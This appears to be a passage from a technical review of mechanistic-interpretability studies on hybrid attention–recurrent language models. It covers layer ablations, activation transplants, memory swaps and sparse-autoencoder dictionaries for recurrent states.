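Borobia and colleagues found that recurrent layers matter more than attention layers when measured by perplexity. Michalak and Abreu found that retrieval fails without attention, and Lee and colleagues found that their models relied mostly on attention. These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things, and Lee and colleagues showed this within a single model, Qwen3.5. They removed each kind of layer and measured the increase in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the correct tokens lower probability.

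| Text | Attention removed | Recurrent layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval questions | +5.3 | +1.5 |
| Books | +1.3 | +3.7 |

On retrieval questions, removing attention hurt the model more than removing the recurrent layers did, and on books the reverse was true. Taking the exponential of this penalty gives the factor by which perplexity rose. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity on books rose about 4-fold without attention and 40-fold without the recurrent layers. These increases are close to the 3.2-fold and 53-fold that Borobia and colleagues found in Falcon-H1, the model that gave the fairer of their two comparisons.

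An average over ordinary text can hide a retrieval failure. Suppose 2 in every 100 tokens depend on an exact lookup, and removing attention adds a penalty of 5 on those tokens and nothing elsewhere. The average penalty rises by only 0.1. If removing the recurrent layers adds a penalty of 1 on every token, the average rises by 1. But on a retrieval test, which scores only the tokens that need a lookup, removing attention adds 5 and removing the recurrent layers adds 1.

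The interventions also measure different things. Removing recurrent layers shows how much the model depends on them for any purpose, while resetting their state at a boundary shows how much information from the earlier text reaches the answer through them. A layer can also be essential mainly for its work on each token separately, as with the first layer of the Mamba model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the token mixers in the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, the model could no longer look up dictionary entries. But when they replaced the three layers with a fixed linear map that processed each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%. For this task, the first three layers only had to re-encode each token in a form the later layers could use.

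### Does a division of labour make hybrids easier to interpret?

Michalak and Abreu argue that strict specialisation would let researchers study a capability by examining only the layers responsible for it, whereas overlapping roles would force them to untangle complex interactions. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) makes the same general case for modular networks. If a hybrid's layers were strictly specialised, a researcher explaining how Qwen3.5-4B found a fact in a document could ignore 24 of its 32 layers.

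The memory-swapping experiment supports a modest version of this argument. The attention layers are a sensible place to start looking if a hybrid copies the wrong number from a document, and the recurrent state is if it switches to the wrong language. The work of Zeng and colleagues shows why this division doesn't completely explain such errors.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B received a dictionary of eight entries and a request for one of them. The first attention layer that could retrieve the answer was layer 19 (counting from zero), directly above three recurrent layers. The output of those three layers at the last token was copied from a prompt asking about one word, such as "banana", into a prompt asking about another, such as "ginger". The model then gave the first word's value in 99% of cases. Transferring only the recurrent states of the three layers worked equally often. The recurrent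 layers therefore determined which entry the attention layer looked up.

This is consistent with the results of Afendulev and colleagues, who cut off the recurrent memory before the question. The recurrent layers could still process the question and pass attention the information it needed to find the target. The two kinds of layer handle different steps of one task here, so a researcher who examined only the attention layers would miss how the model selected its target. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found that in some hybrids, recurrent layers above the last attention layer can also retrieve facts.

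Removing the same three layers' mixers from Qwen3.5-9B cut the share of layer 19's attention on the correct entry from 83% to 6%. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers still retrieved the answer, so the three layers would have seemed unimportant from accuracy alone. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%.

To establish specialisation, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this the gold standard for showing that a system has separate modules. The results for lookup and answer language come close to meeting that standard.

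But a network can produce a double dissociation without having dedicated modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to connect written words with their meanings. It used both feed-forward and recurrent connections for all words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections, while abstract words depended more on the feed-forward ones. Damaging either set therefore hurt one kind of word more than the other. Lookup failed completely without the KV cache, which is stronger evidence of dedicated modules than a relative deficit like this. The results for characters are weaker evidence, since most models could adopt them to some extent from either memory.

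Dividing a network into parts does not guarantee that the parts will specialise. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that even fairly separate parts of small networks could end up with almost the same function. The layers of a hybrid are not very separate, since they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

Functions can also be separable when they share the same components. Saha and colleagues studied recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. In some of these networks, removing particular units never impaired one task without also harming the other. They then applied a linear transformation to the network's activity to find combinations of units. Removing some combinations impaired mainly one task, and removing others impaired mainly the other. A similar method might separate the functions of a hybrid's recurrent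 state, which evidently carries the answer language, the character, the theme of a list and the target of a lookup. Knowing that an influence came through the recurrent state narrows the search, but the researcher still has to separate it from everything else stored there.

Any division of labour between attention and recurrent layers is specific to the trained model. It was less clear in the largest Falcon-H1 than in the smaller ones, and Lee and colleagues changed it considerably with fine-tuning alone. If a developer fine-tunes a hybrid, researchers need to repeat these tests before relying on earlier findings about what each memory does.

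## Can recurrent layers in a hybrid look up facts themselves?

Recurrent layers in some hybrids can look up facts themselves, but this usually has only a small effect on the model's answer. In the experiments described so far, recurrent layers determined what attention looked up, and attention did the lookup. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale and colleagues found the same division of labour, but they also found that recurrent layers above a hybrid's last attention layer can retrieve a fact from their own state.

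### Transplanting a vector between two stories

The test uses questions that take two steps to answer. For example, a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and the question asks where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, before it can find "garden". Kale and colleagues call the intermediate result, here "Alice", the key. This key is information in the residual stream, not one of the key vectors that a layer computes for every token.

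A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. At an intermediate layer, the vector at the last token might hold the key, the finished answer, or only a pointer to the row of the story that contains the answer. To tell these apart, the researchers copy the vector from one story, the donor, into another, the recipient. Row 14 of the donor states that Alice is in the office. The recipient's question is about a pen, and its 17 facts are arranged so that each possibility would lead the model to answer with a different place.

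| If the copied vector holds | The relevant fact is | The answer moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| the finished answer | Alice is in the office (donor) | office |
| the key, Alice | Alice is in the garden (recipient) | garden |
| a pointer to row 14 | Bob is in the kitchen (recipient, row 14) | kitchen |
| none of these | Carol is in the hall (recipient) | hall, no more than by chance |

The recipient gives no location for the ball's owner, so a vector that held only the word "ball" would not be enough to produce a location. The transplant replaces the last token's vector at the input to one chosen layer, and the remaining layers finish the computation using the recipient's facts. Repeating this at every layer shows what the vector holds at each depth.

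The measurements use logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in an answer's logit caused by the transplant, then

$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \quad \pi = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \quad \alpha = \Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

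These are the key effect, the position effect and the donor-answer effect. Subtracting the change for "hall" removes any effect the transplant has equally on all the places. The recipient's three places also rotate through the roles, so that a model's preference for one word is not mistaken for a lookup.

At its peak in Nemotron-H-8B, the key effect was 1.13 and the position effect 0.36. The transplant therefore multiplied the odds of "garden" against "hall" by 3.1 and those of "kitchen" against "hall" by 1.4, so the vector held mainly the key and, more weakly, a pointer to the row. When the two indicated different places, the key's place ranked first among seven candidates in only 39% of cases, against 14% by chance.

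The names and places here stand in for the original test material. For the profiles, the researchers used lists of three-letter codes and numbers, and sentences about friends and apartment numbers. They used the version with objects, owners and places mainly in the memory experiments described below.

### Where the key becomes an answer

Kale and colleagues ran the transplant on five sequential hybrids, two parallel hybrids and five Transformers. They define the resolving layer as the one across which the donor-answer effect rises most. In all 23 profiles (two tasks for eleven models and one for the twelfth), the key effect peaked at the input to the resolving layer and fell across it. In Nemotron-H-8B, the resolving layer is layer 40, counting from zero, which is the last of the model's four attention layers. A linear probe could already decode the key at layer 29, so the key was present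 well before it had its greatest effect.

The peak and the rise come from the same transplants, so some agreement between them could be accidental. Kale and colleagues estimate that an attention layer picked at random from the stretch where the answer forms would match the peak in about three of the nine model families, but all nine matched. In Granite-4.0-H-Micro, though, the peak exceeded the next-highest value by only 0.01 logits, so its exact location means little.

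In the three hybrids where the resolving layer was also the last attention layer, the effect of the key disappeared across that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has attention in every layer, the effect fell by only about a quarter. A probe could still identify the key after the resolving layer in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 33% by guessing, so the layer changes whether the remaining layers can use the key but does not erase it.

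Adding up the rises in the donor-answer effect for each kind of layer shows which kind does the conversion. In Nemotron-H-8B, attention layers were only 4 of the 28 token mixers but accounted for 95% of the total rise. Recurrent layers accounted for no more than an eighth of the total in any sequential hybrid. When the answers were places instead of numbers, attention's share in Nemotron-H-8B fell to 86%, and 9% of the rise occurred in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer.

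### How the key reaches attention

To test whether recurrent layers supply the key, Kale and colleagues took two donors that differed only in whether the key was Alice or Bob. During the Alice run, they replaced the outputs of certain recurrent layers at the last token with those from the Bob run, then transplanted the resulting vector into the recipient. If these outputs carry the key, the recipient should look up Bob's place instead of Alice's. They compared the layers that had raised the key effect most with an equal number that had barely changed it.

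| Model | Selected layers: Bob's lookup gained | Selected layers: Alice's lookup left | Control layers: Bob's lookup gained | Control layers: Alice's lookup left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 31% | 10% | 26% | 72% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 17% | 8% | 2% | 99% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 39% | 70% | 0% | 98% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 51% | 30% | 2% | 100% |

Each percentage is relative to the effect of an ordinary transplant for the same person. In three of the models, the swap removed most of the lookup for Alice but created at most about half of the lookup for Bob, and in Nemotron-H-8B the control layers created almost as much of the lookup for Bob. The results are therefore better evidence that attention needs these outputs to find Alice than that the outputs carry the whole key. Swapping outputs between donors with the same key but different answers left the lookup practically unchanged,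 so general damage does not explain the loss.

Zeng and colleagues redirected lookups in Qwen3.5-9B by moving recurrent states between prompts. They also found that the recurrent layers affect attention mostly through its queries. When they computed the queries as if the three layers below had done no mixing, attention's preference for the right dictionary entry fell from 5.45 to 1.36 on a logarithmic scale. Computing the keys this way reduced it only to 4.80.

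Another type of recurrent layer can also make this contribution. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding Mamba-2 layers in a 7-billion-parameter Granite hybrid with the Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when the layers were missing and 14% when a linear map replaced them.

Most of the reading in the resolving layer happens in a few attention heads. Kale and colleagues recorded how the transplant changed each head's output, then added the changes from only eight heads to an otherwise untouched recipient. This reproduced practically all of the key effect in Nemotron-H-8B and 93% to 96% of it in Nemotron 3 Nano, but only 69% to 75% in Granite-4.0-H-Micro, where the reading is spread over more of the 32 heads. Giving the heads the outputs they had produced in the donor story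 removed most of the effect, so the heads must compute the answer from the recipient's facts.

In Nemotron 3 Nano, the key effect falls twice, at attention layers 33 and 42. Between them it builds up again, mostly at recurrent layer 37. After the researchers removed the key from the layers before 33, replacing the output of layer 37 eliminated 64% of the remaining lookup.

### Swapping the memory after the last attention layer

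In these hybrids, between two and eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. These layers cannot pass the key to attention, so any lookup they perform has to use their own memory. Kale and colleagues tested for such a lookup by changing what that memory holds.

The test prompt again asks where the ball is, with Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen. The replacement recurrent states come from two other prompts, which contain the same people and places but ask about Carol's cup, which is in the hall. One keeps Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swaps their locations. At the last token of the test prompt, the researchers replace the recurrent states in every layer after the last attention layer with those from one of these two prompts. Everything else, including the recent inputs stored by the short convolutions, comes from the test prompt, so any difference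 in the results must come from the recurrent state.

If the layers look up Alice in the exchanged memory, "kitchen" should gain. If they only pass on the answer of the prompt that supplied the memory, "hall" should gain. The researchers compare the two installed memories and require "kitchen" to gain on both of its rivals:

$$\sigma_{\text{test}} = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{garden}), \qquad \sigma_{\text{own}} = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

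Here $\Delta\ell$ is the logit with the exchanged memory minus the logit with the original memory. Raising $e$ to these scores gives the factors by which the exchange multiplied the odds. Four of the seven hybrids passed.

| Model | Recurrent layers after last attention | Odds of kitchen against garden | Odds of kitchen against hall | Stories where both rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 | × 2.0 | 100% |
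| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 | 99% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 | 99% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | × 1.3 | × 1.2 | 91% |

Two controls support the interpretation that these layers look up Alice. In the first, swapping two places that the question did not depend on changed the odds in Nemotron-H-8B by a factor of only 1.06. In the second, the researchers rearranged the memory prompt so that Alice's new place was in another person's row. The place tied to Alice still gained more than the place now in her old row, by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, the only two models tested this way. This result held in 98% of stories in each model.

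The effect rarely changes the model's answer, because attention has usually put "garden" several logits ahead by the time these layers run. With a lead of 4 logits, the odds are about 55 to 1, and dividing them by 2.7 still leaves about 20 to 1. In Nemotron-H-8B, installing the exchanged memory instead of the unexchanged one lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

The memory matters more when attention has not already produced an answer. Kale and colleagues removed the last attention layer's update at the final token and repeated the swap. The swapped-in place then replaced the test prompt's answer as the top-ranked answer more often than before. The increase was 22 percentage points of the stories in Nemotron-H-8B and 11 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, but only 4.4 in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 1.4 in Nemotron 3 Nano.

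So recurrent layers can complete the second step, from Alice to her location, without the last attention layer's update. But the earlier attention layers were still running and probably helped with the first step. In all five sequential hybrids in the main panel, the largest jump in how well a probe could read the key occurred across an attention layer. By chance, this would happen in at most about one in 3,000 such panels. The swap therefore doesn't show that recurrent layers could get from the ball to Alice and then to the garden without any attention.

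### Which hybrids read their memory

The three hybrids without a detectable read are RecurrentGemma-9B, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The obvious explanation for RecurrentGemma is that its state is a vector whose entries update separately, so it does not store values under keys that a query could match. But the other two have Mamba-2 layers, like the four hybrids with a detectable read. Checks also confirmed that the installed state had reached both models, which rules out the silent error that Afendulev and colleagues warned about.

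The two Nano v2 models are the most puzzling comparison, because only the smaller one reads its memory. NVIDIA made this 9-billion-parameter model by removing parts of the 12-billion-parameter one and training the result to imitate the original, so neither the original training text nor the type of recurrent layer can explain the difference. Pruning may have shifted work to the late recurrent layers, since the smaller model has eight of them after its last attention layer and the larger one has four. But Nemotron 3 Nano also has four and shows the effect, so the number of these layers alone doesn't explain it.

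A recurrent layer's capacity to store facts may matter less than whether training taught the model to use it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear-attention models can learn substantial recall when trained directly on recall, but that ordinary language-model training does not reliably produce this ability. Similar layers could therefore behave differently, though this does not explain why pruning would make a difference.

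The kind of fact matters too. When the facts were room numbers instead of places, swapping the memory had no measurable effect in Nemotron-H-8B, although the model answered these questions more reliably than the ones about places. In Granite-4.0-H-Small, the odds changed by a factor of only 1.07. Kale and colleagues suspected that this was because each number took several tokens, but single-token numbers did no better, and writing the numbers as words helped only slightly. The researchers have no explanation for the difference between places and numbers.

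All of this evidence comes from generated lists of facts, which the models continued as plain text without a chat format. Each test of individual components covered three or four hybrids and included only models that answered at least 60% of the unmodified questions correctly. For example, much of the evidence on how the key reaches attention comes from Granite-4.0-H-Micro, but that model was not accurate enough for the memory swap. Writing the facts as a paragraph gave similar results in all four models that met the threshold, but nobody has yet tested the read on natural documents.

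The models also differ in training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of architecture. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* takes a more controlled approach, pretraining 340-million-parameter hybrids with attention layers in chosen positions.

### Zeroing, resetting and substituting

The memory swap conflicts with two broader claims. Michalak and Abreu concluded that only attention performs retrieval in hybrids. Afendulev and colleagues concluded that the recurrent state is not an addressable memory, meaning one the model can search for a particular item. Neither claim holds for all hybrids, since in four of them a recurrent layer's answer depended on what its memory stored under the right key. But the measurements behind the claims can still be correct, because the three studies tested different models and addressed different questions.

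Michalak and Abreu zeroed the outputs of attention heads in RecurrentGemma and Jamba. The memory swap also found nothing in RecurrentGemma-9B, so the two studies agree on the one model they both tested. But zeroing attention can't show whether the recurrent layers can do a lookup, because, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge, it distorts everything that later layers compute. If attention helps compute the key, zeroing it leaves the recurrent layers without the key they need, even if their memory still holds the answer.

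Afendulev and colleagues instead emptied either the recurrent state or the KV cache before the question and kept the other. Retrieval from the recurrent state scored zero, but they counted only exact answers, so a shift in the odds like those in the memory swap could easily have gone undetected. They also combined memories from two different texts, and the value always came from the text that supplied the KV cache. Attention was intact and had a much stronger influence there, so a weaker influence from the recurrent state would not show in the answer.

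They also did not study any of the seven models used in the memory swap. They could not have seen a read after the last attention layer in Qwen3.5-4B, one of their two main models, because the layer pattern that Qwen lists ends with attention.

Kale and colleagues disturbed the same five recurrent layers in Nemotron-H-8B in three ways, which shows how much the verdict depends on the method.

| Change to the five layers after the last attention layer | Drop in accuracy |
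|---|---|
| zero their outputs | 19.1 points |
| replace their outputs with averages from other prompts | 2.5 points |
| exchange two places in their memory | 2.8 points |

Zeroing these layers causes a 19-point drop, which makes them look important to the task, while replacing their output with its average suggests that the model could nearly do without them. The average is a fairer test of how much an ordinary answer depends on the layers. Zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so much of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar input. Only the exchange shows whether the layers look anything up, because the two memories it compares both come from ordinary prompts and differ only in where Alice and Bob are.

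Removing a component can also fail to reveal that it controls the answer. Suppose one block of layers adds 5 to the score of the requested entry and later blocks add 1. Without the first block, the remaining 1 is still enough to select the right entry, so accuracy does not change. If the first block's output is instead replaced with its output from a prompt about a different entry, that entry scores 5 and the requested one scores 1, so the model selects the wrong entry. Zeng and colleagues explain their results in Qwen3.5-9B this way. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the removal and replacement tests depend on different quantities, neither of which limits the other.

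The two tests can give almost opposite results. In Qwen3.5-27B, Zeng and colleagues found five blocks of recurrent layers that together direct attention to the requested entry. Without the mixing in those blocks, the model still answered every question correctly, but transplanting their outputs from another prompt changed the answer in 98% of cases.

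## How can the contents of a recurrent state be read and tested?

Exchanging whole recurrent states can show that something in them controls a model's answer. Zeng and colleagues redirected lookups in Qwen3.5-9B this way, while exchanging the states of two other blocks of layers had no effect. But an exchange moves everything in a state at once, so researchers have to decode the state or take it apart to learn what it holds. They have tried this with the whole state, the write that a single token makes, and vectors computed from the state.

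### Decoding the whole state

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) trained a decoder to turn Mamba's state back into text. One copy of the model, with fixed weights, read a passage. A second copy started from the first copy's final recurrent states and stored convolution inputs, and learned to reproduce the passage. For the model with 130 million parameters, the overlap between original and reconstruction, on a scale up to 100, was 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. In news text, its reconstructions left out 50.8% of the numbers, a higher share than for any other part of speech. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the figure for numbers fell to 22.7%. Reconstruction was also worse for names of organisations and for tweets in African American Vernacular English. The kinds of token that Mamba lost tended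 to be rare in its training data.

The decoder may miss information that is in the state because it never learned to read the form in which that information is stored. Like a linear probe, it may also recover information that the model does not use. It is unclear how a token's position affects recovery. Hossain and colleagues report that tokens at the start of a passage went missing up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the figure they cite describes more errors at later positions. Both could be true, since a decoder's mistakes accumulate as it generates text.

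In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) combined decoding with an intervention. They gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up, then a phone book. Because the name came first, the models could have stored only the matching number, yet accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. The researchers also trained linear probes on the states in a version with professions instead of numbers. With the marker, the probes identified the right profession more reliably and in earlier layers, so the marker had changed what the layers stored.

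They then took the gate values from the run with the marker, at only the ten digits of the right phone number, and used them in the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the marker. Putting the gate values from the run without the marker into the run with it lowered accuracy by as much. Without the marker, a token's vector took nearly ten layers to show clearly that the entry was relevant, and the gates responded several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already run. A fact may therefore be missing from a state that had room for it, because the token's vector did not show that the fact was relevant until after the layer had run.

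How much a state holds also predicts its importance poorly. Any matrix is a sum of outer products at right angles to one another, and the sizes of these products are its singular values. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the singular values in each state of Qwen3-Next that exceeded a ten-thousandth of the largest. About half of the recurrent heads never had more than a few (low rank), while the rest approached the maximum of 128 (high rank). Each head stayed in the same group on prose, code and mathematics. Sun and colleagues found the low-rank heads indispensable and many of the high-rank ones redundant. Pruning redundant heads saved 38.9% of cache memory and largely preserved accuracy.

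*SPARE* (2026) compresses hybrid models by exploiting redundancy within each state. It collects states from sample texts, finds a few directions that account for most of their magnitude, and then stores only the coordinates along those directions. This makes the state smaller but no easier to interpret, because the directions are chosen by magnitude and each need not correspond to one kind of content.

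### Why a dictionary of vectors fits badly

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find directions with separate meanings, but those in *Qwen-Scope* and those for Evo 2 work on vectors from the residual stream. A write to a recurrent state is a matrix, the outer product of a key and a value. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, keys and values have 128 numbers each, so the state of one head has 16,384. A researcher can flatten this state into a vector and train an ordinary autoencoder on it, but the learned features will rarely be outer products, as writes are.

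Rank-one and unrestricted features behave differently when the model reads the state. If a feature is the outer product of $p = (1, 0)$ and $r = (3, 4)$, reading it with any query returns a multiple of (3, 4), so the query can only scale the feature's effect. If the feature is the identity matrix, the query (1, 0) returns (1, 0) and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 1), so the kind of effect depends entirely on the query. A single token could not have written the identity matrix, because building it takes two outer products. An unrestricted feature in Qwen3.5-0.8B can combine up to 128 outer products.

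*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts each feature, or atom, to one outer product $p_i r_i^\top$. The key part $p_i$ determines which queries read the atom, and the value part $r_i$ determines what those queries return. Each atom needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

### Replacing one write

Young ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens and saved the states of layers 1, 9 and 17. For each head, Young trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 atoms to reconstruct the head's state, minus its average, from at most 32 atoms at a time. In the head Young studied most, in layer 9, only 316 atoms remained in use. Some have recognisable triggers, such as punctuation next to the numerals of a list or pieces of a newly introduced name. Young calls 222 of the 316 atoms "registers" because they resemble the writes the model makes where they are active. The resemblance is loose, with an average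 cosine of 0.26 (an angle of about 75 degrees). The other 94, called "bundles", are nearly at right angles to those writes.

To test an atom, Young picks a token where that atom is the most active, subtracts the model's own write $b_t k_t v_t^\top$ from the state, and adds the atom scaled by its activation. The model then continues as usual, and Young measures the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones, which is 0 if they are identical. In separate comparisons, Young deletes the write without replacing it or replaces it with a random outer product scaled by the same activation.

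| Layer | Positions | Median divergence with atom | With write deleted | With random product | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of all 4,851 positions. In the other heads of layer 9, the rate ranged from 82.6% to 93.2%. Random products did more damage than deletion, so an atom's direction matters. But the atoms repaired only part of the damage, and in layers 1 and 17 they lowered the median divergence by less than a third.

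### Predicting the effect of a write

Because the recurrence is linear, the effect of a small extra write is fairly easy to follow. Suppose a researcher adds $\varepsilon\, p\, r^\top$ to the state at position $t_0$ and leaves the layer's later inputs alone. The edited and unedited runs then make the same later additions, which cancel when one state is subtracted from the other. At each step, the difference $D$ between the states changes only through decay and erasure:

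$$D_s = a_s (I - b_s k_s k_s^\top) D_{s-1}, \qquad D_{t_0} = \varepsilon\, p\, r^\top$$

If $p$ is nearly at right angles to the later keys, erasure hardly touches the extra write and only the forget gates $a_s$ shrink it. A query $q_t$ then returns $r$, scaled by what is left and by how well $p$ matches the query. The resulting change in a token's score is

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{tok}} \approx \varepsilon\, G\, (p^\top q_t)(r^\top e_{\text{tok}}), \qquad G = \prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} a_s$$

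Here $e_{\text{tok}}$ is the vector we get when the layer's output matrix maps the token's output embedding, which the model uses to score that token, into the 128-dimensional value space. For example, if the gate is 0.98 at each of 50 steps, $G$ is about 0.36. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, $p^\top q_t$ is 0.5 and $r^\top e_{\text{tok}}$ is 4, the score then rises by about 0.73.

Young prints the formula with the two parts of the atom swapped, so that the value part is matched with the query. That would be correct for a state with values as rows, which is how Yang and colleagues and *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) write it, but the recurrence in *WriteSAE* has keys as rows. The mismatch is probably only in the notation. Young reports that the sign of the match between query and atom agreed with the sign of the measured change in all 10,000 trials, which would be unlikely if the experiments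 had paired the wrong parts.

The formula fits the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted $G$ to the measurements, with a separate number for each combination of prompt, atom and scored token. The high $R^2$ is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula with that much freedom can match data it could not have predicted. The fit also holds only for the model's top few candidates, and $R^2$ drops to about 0.05 for the 50th-ranked token.

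A harder test was to choose a token, calculate which value should raise its score, and write that value at one position. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16, and $R^2$ was −0.06. The formula therefore predicts the direction of an effect reasonably well but its size poorly.

Stronger edits did change the model's output. Young wrote the calculated direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. Tokens the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third of them before. By the paper's counts, those 300 trials used only two target tokens, each tested with 30 prompts at five positions. Tokens from the other three groups, most of which initially ranked about 10,000th or lower, never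 appeared.

### Where replacement fails

Young repeated the test on one head in each of several other models, with mixed results. By chance, the atom would do better than deletion 50% of the time.

| Model | Cosine between registers and the model's writes | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (layer 9) | 0.262 | 91.2% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% |
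| RWKV-7-1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |

The atoms that most resemble a model's writes are evidently not the best replacements for them. Mamba-2's atoms resemble its writes the least of any model in the table, yet their replacement rate is nearly the best. DeltaNet's atoms resemble its writes almost perfectly, but their replacement rate is at chance. Young's explanation for DeltaNet is that it has no decay gate, so old writes never fade and one direction built up over the whole text dominates the state. An atom trained on that state represents the accumulated history instead of the latest write.

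Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee success either. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-4B had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, but its atoms were useless as replacements. Young concludes that the training objective needs to directly reward alignment with writes.

Young also argues that the fit depends on a layer's write rule, and builds atoms to match each rule, using one outer product for Gated DeltaNet, two for RWKV-7 and a diagonal update for Mamba-2. The formula for a token's score failed on Mamba-2, with an $R^2$ of −0.07, as did the attempt to steer its text. But the write rule can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues write Mamba-2's update as an outer product of value and key, the same form as in Gated DeltaNet, so the label "diagonal" is doubtful. The formula failed equally on Qwen3.5-4B, which has the same write rule as the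 smaller model where it worked.

The individual atoms also change between training runs. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random seed, the numbers of registers and bundles varied by only 4% to 12%, but under 1% of atoms had a close counterpart in the other run. A label such as "proper-noun register" therefore depends as much on the particular dictionary as on the model.

### What beating deletion says about meaning

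If an atom beats deletion, it is closer to the missing write than no write at all, in some way that affects the output. This is a low bar, partly because Young's deletion removes only the token's addition and keeps its erasure, as knockout does in Gated DeltaNet. The old value is erased and nothing replaces it. *PACE* (2026), a method for storing recurrent states with four bits per number, instead treats the erasure and addition as a single write. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, Young's deletion moves the state by 5 units, whereas skipping the second token's whole update moves it by only 1. Skipping the whole update would be the fairer comparison, and an atom could easily beat Young's deletion but lose to that.

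A simpler method also did just as well on the main model. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the states, took its reconstruction of the current state, kept only the largest outer product in it, and scaled this to the size of the missing write. This replacement beat deletion at 91.36% of positions in layer 9, against 91.25% for the atoms. The outer product summarises the whole state and is not tied to the current token, so putting back something typical of the state is apparently enough to pass the test. On Mamba-2, the atoms did better than the simpler method, with 82.9% against 76.3% in a smaller version of the test.

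The importance of a single write is also hard to judge. For a typical register, deleting one write changed the model's top prediction at 70% of positions, and the atom still changed it at 42%. Yet deleting the writes at every position where a register was active, across 20 passages, raised the prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token. Young does not reconcile these figures.

Evidence about meaning has to come from predicting a particular change in behaviour. While Qwen3.5-4B wrote 400 tokens, Young amplified atoms that were most active at sentence boundaries, and line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random atoms at twice the dose raised them slightly, to 19.0. The effect is specific to the sentence-boundary atoms, but someone who knew only when they were active might have expected more line breaks. In another head, amplifying atoms associated with proper nouns did not change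 the rate of capitalised words. The memory swap by Kale and colleagues was a stricter test because they specified in advance which place should gain if a layer looked up the right person.

### Activation subspace bottlenecks

Mohan and colleagues weight hidden vectors by implicit attention and add them up in each layer, which gives a single vector per layer for the whole text, with 768 entries in the 130-million-parameter Mamba. Their method does not examine the state matrix or the writes to it. They describe the weights as measuring how much each token contributes, but the formula as printed averages how much each token draws from earlier ones.

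Mohan and colleagues chose where to intervene by splitting the network's parameters into sparsely used parts and using entropy to measure how evenly each layer relied on them. Layer 20 of 24 stood out, with an entropy of 1.19 compared with an average of 1.04 in the first 19 layers. Removing it also disrupted the output far more than removing either neighbour. They call this layer a bottleneck and trace much of the effect to the learned constant that helps to set Mamba's step size. They then zeroed each of the 668 selected entries in turn, multiplied the 435 that mattered most by 5, and multiplied another 155 by 2.

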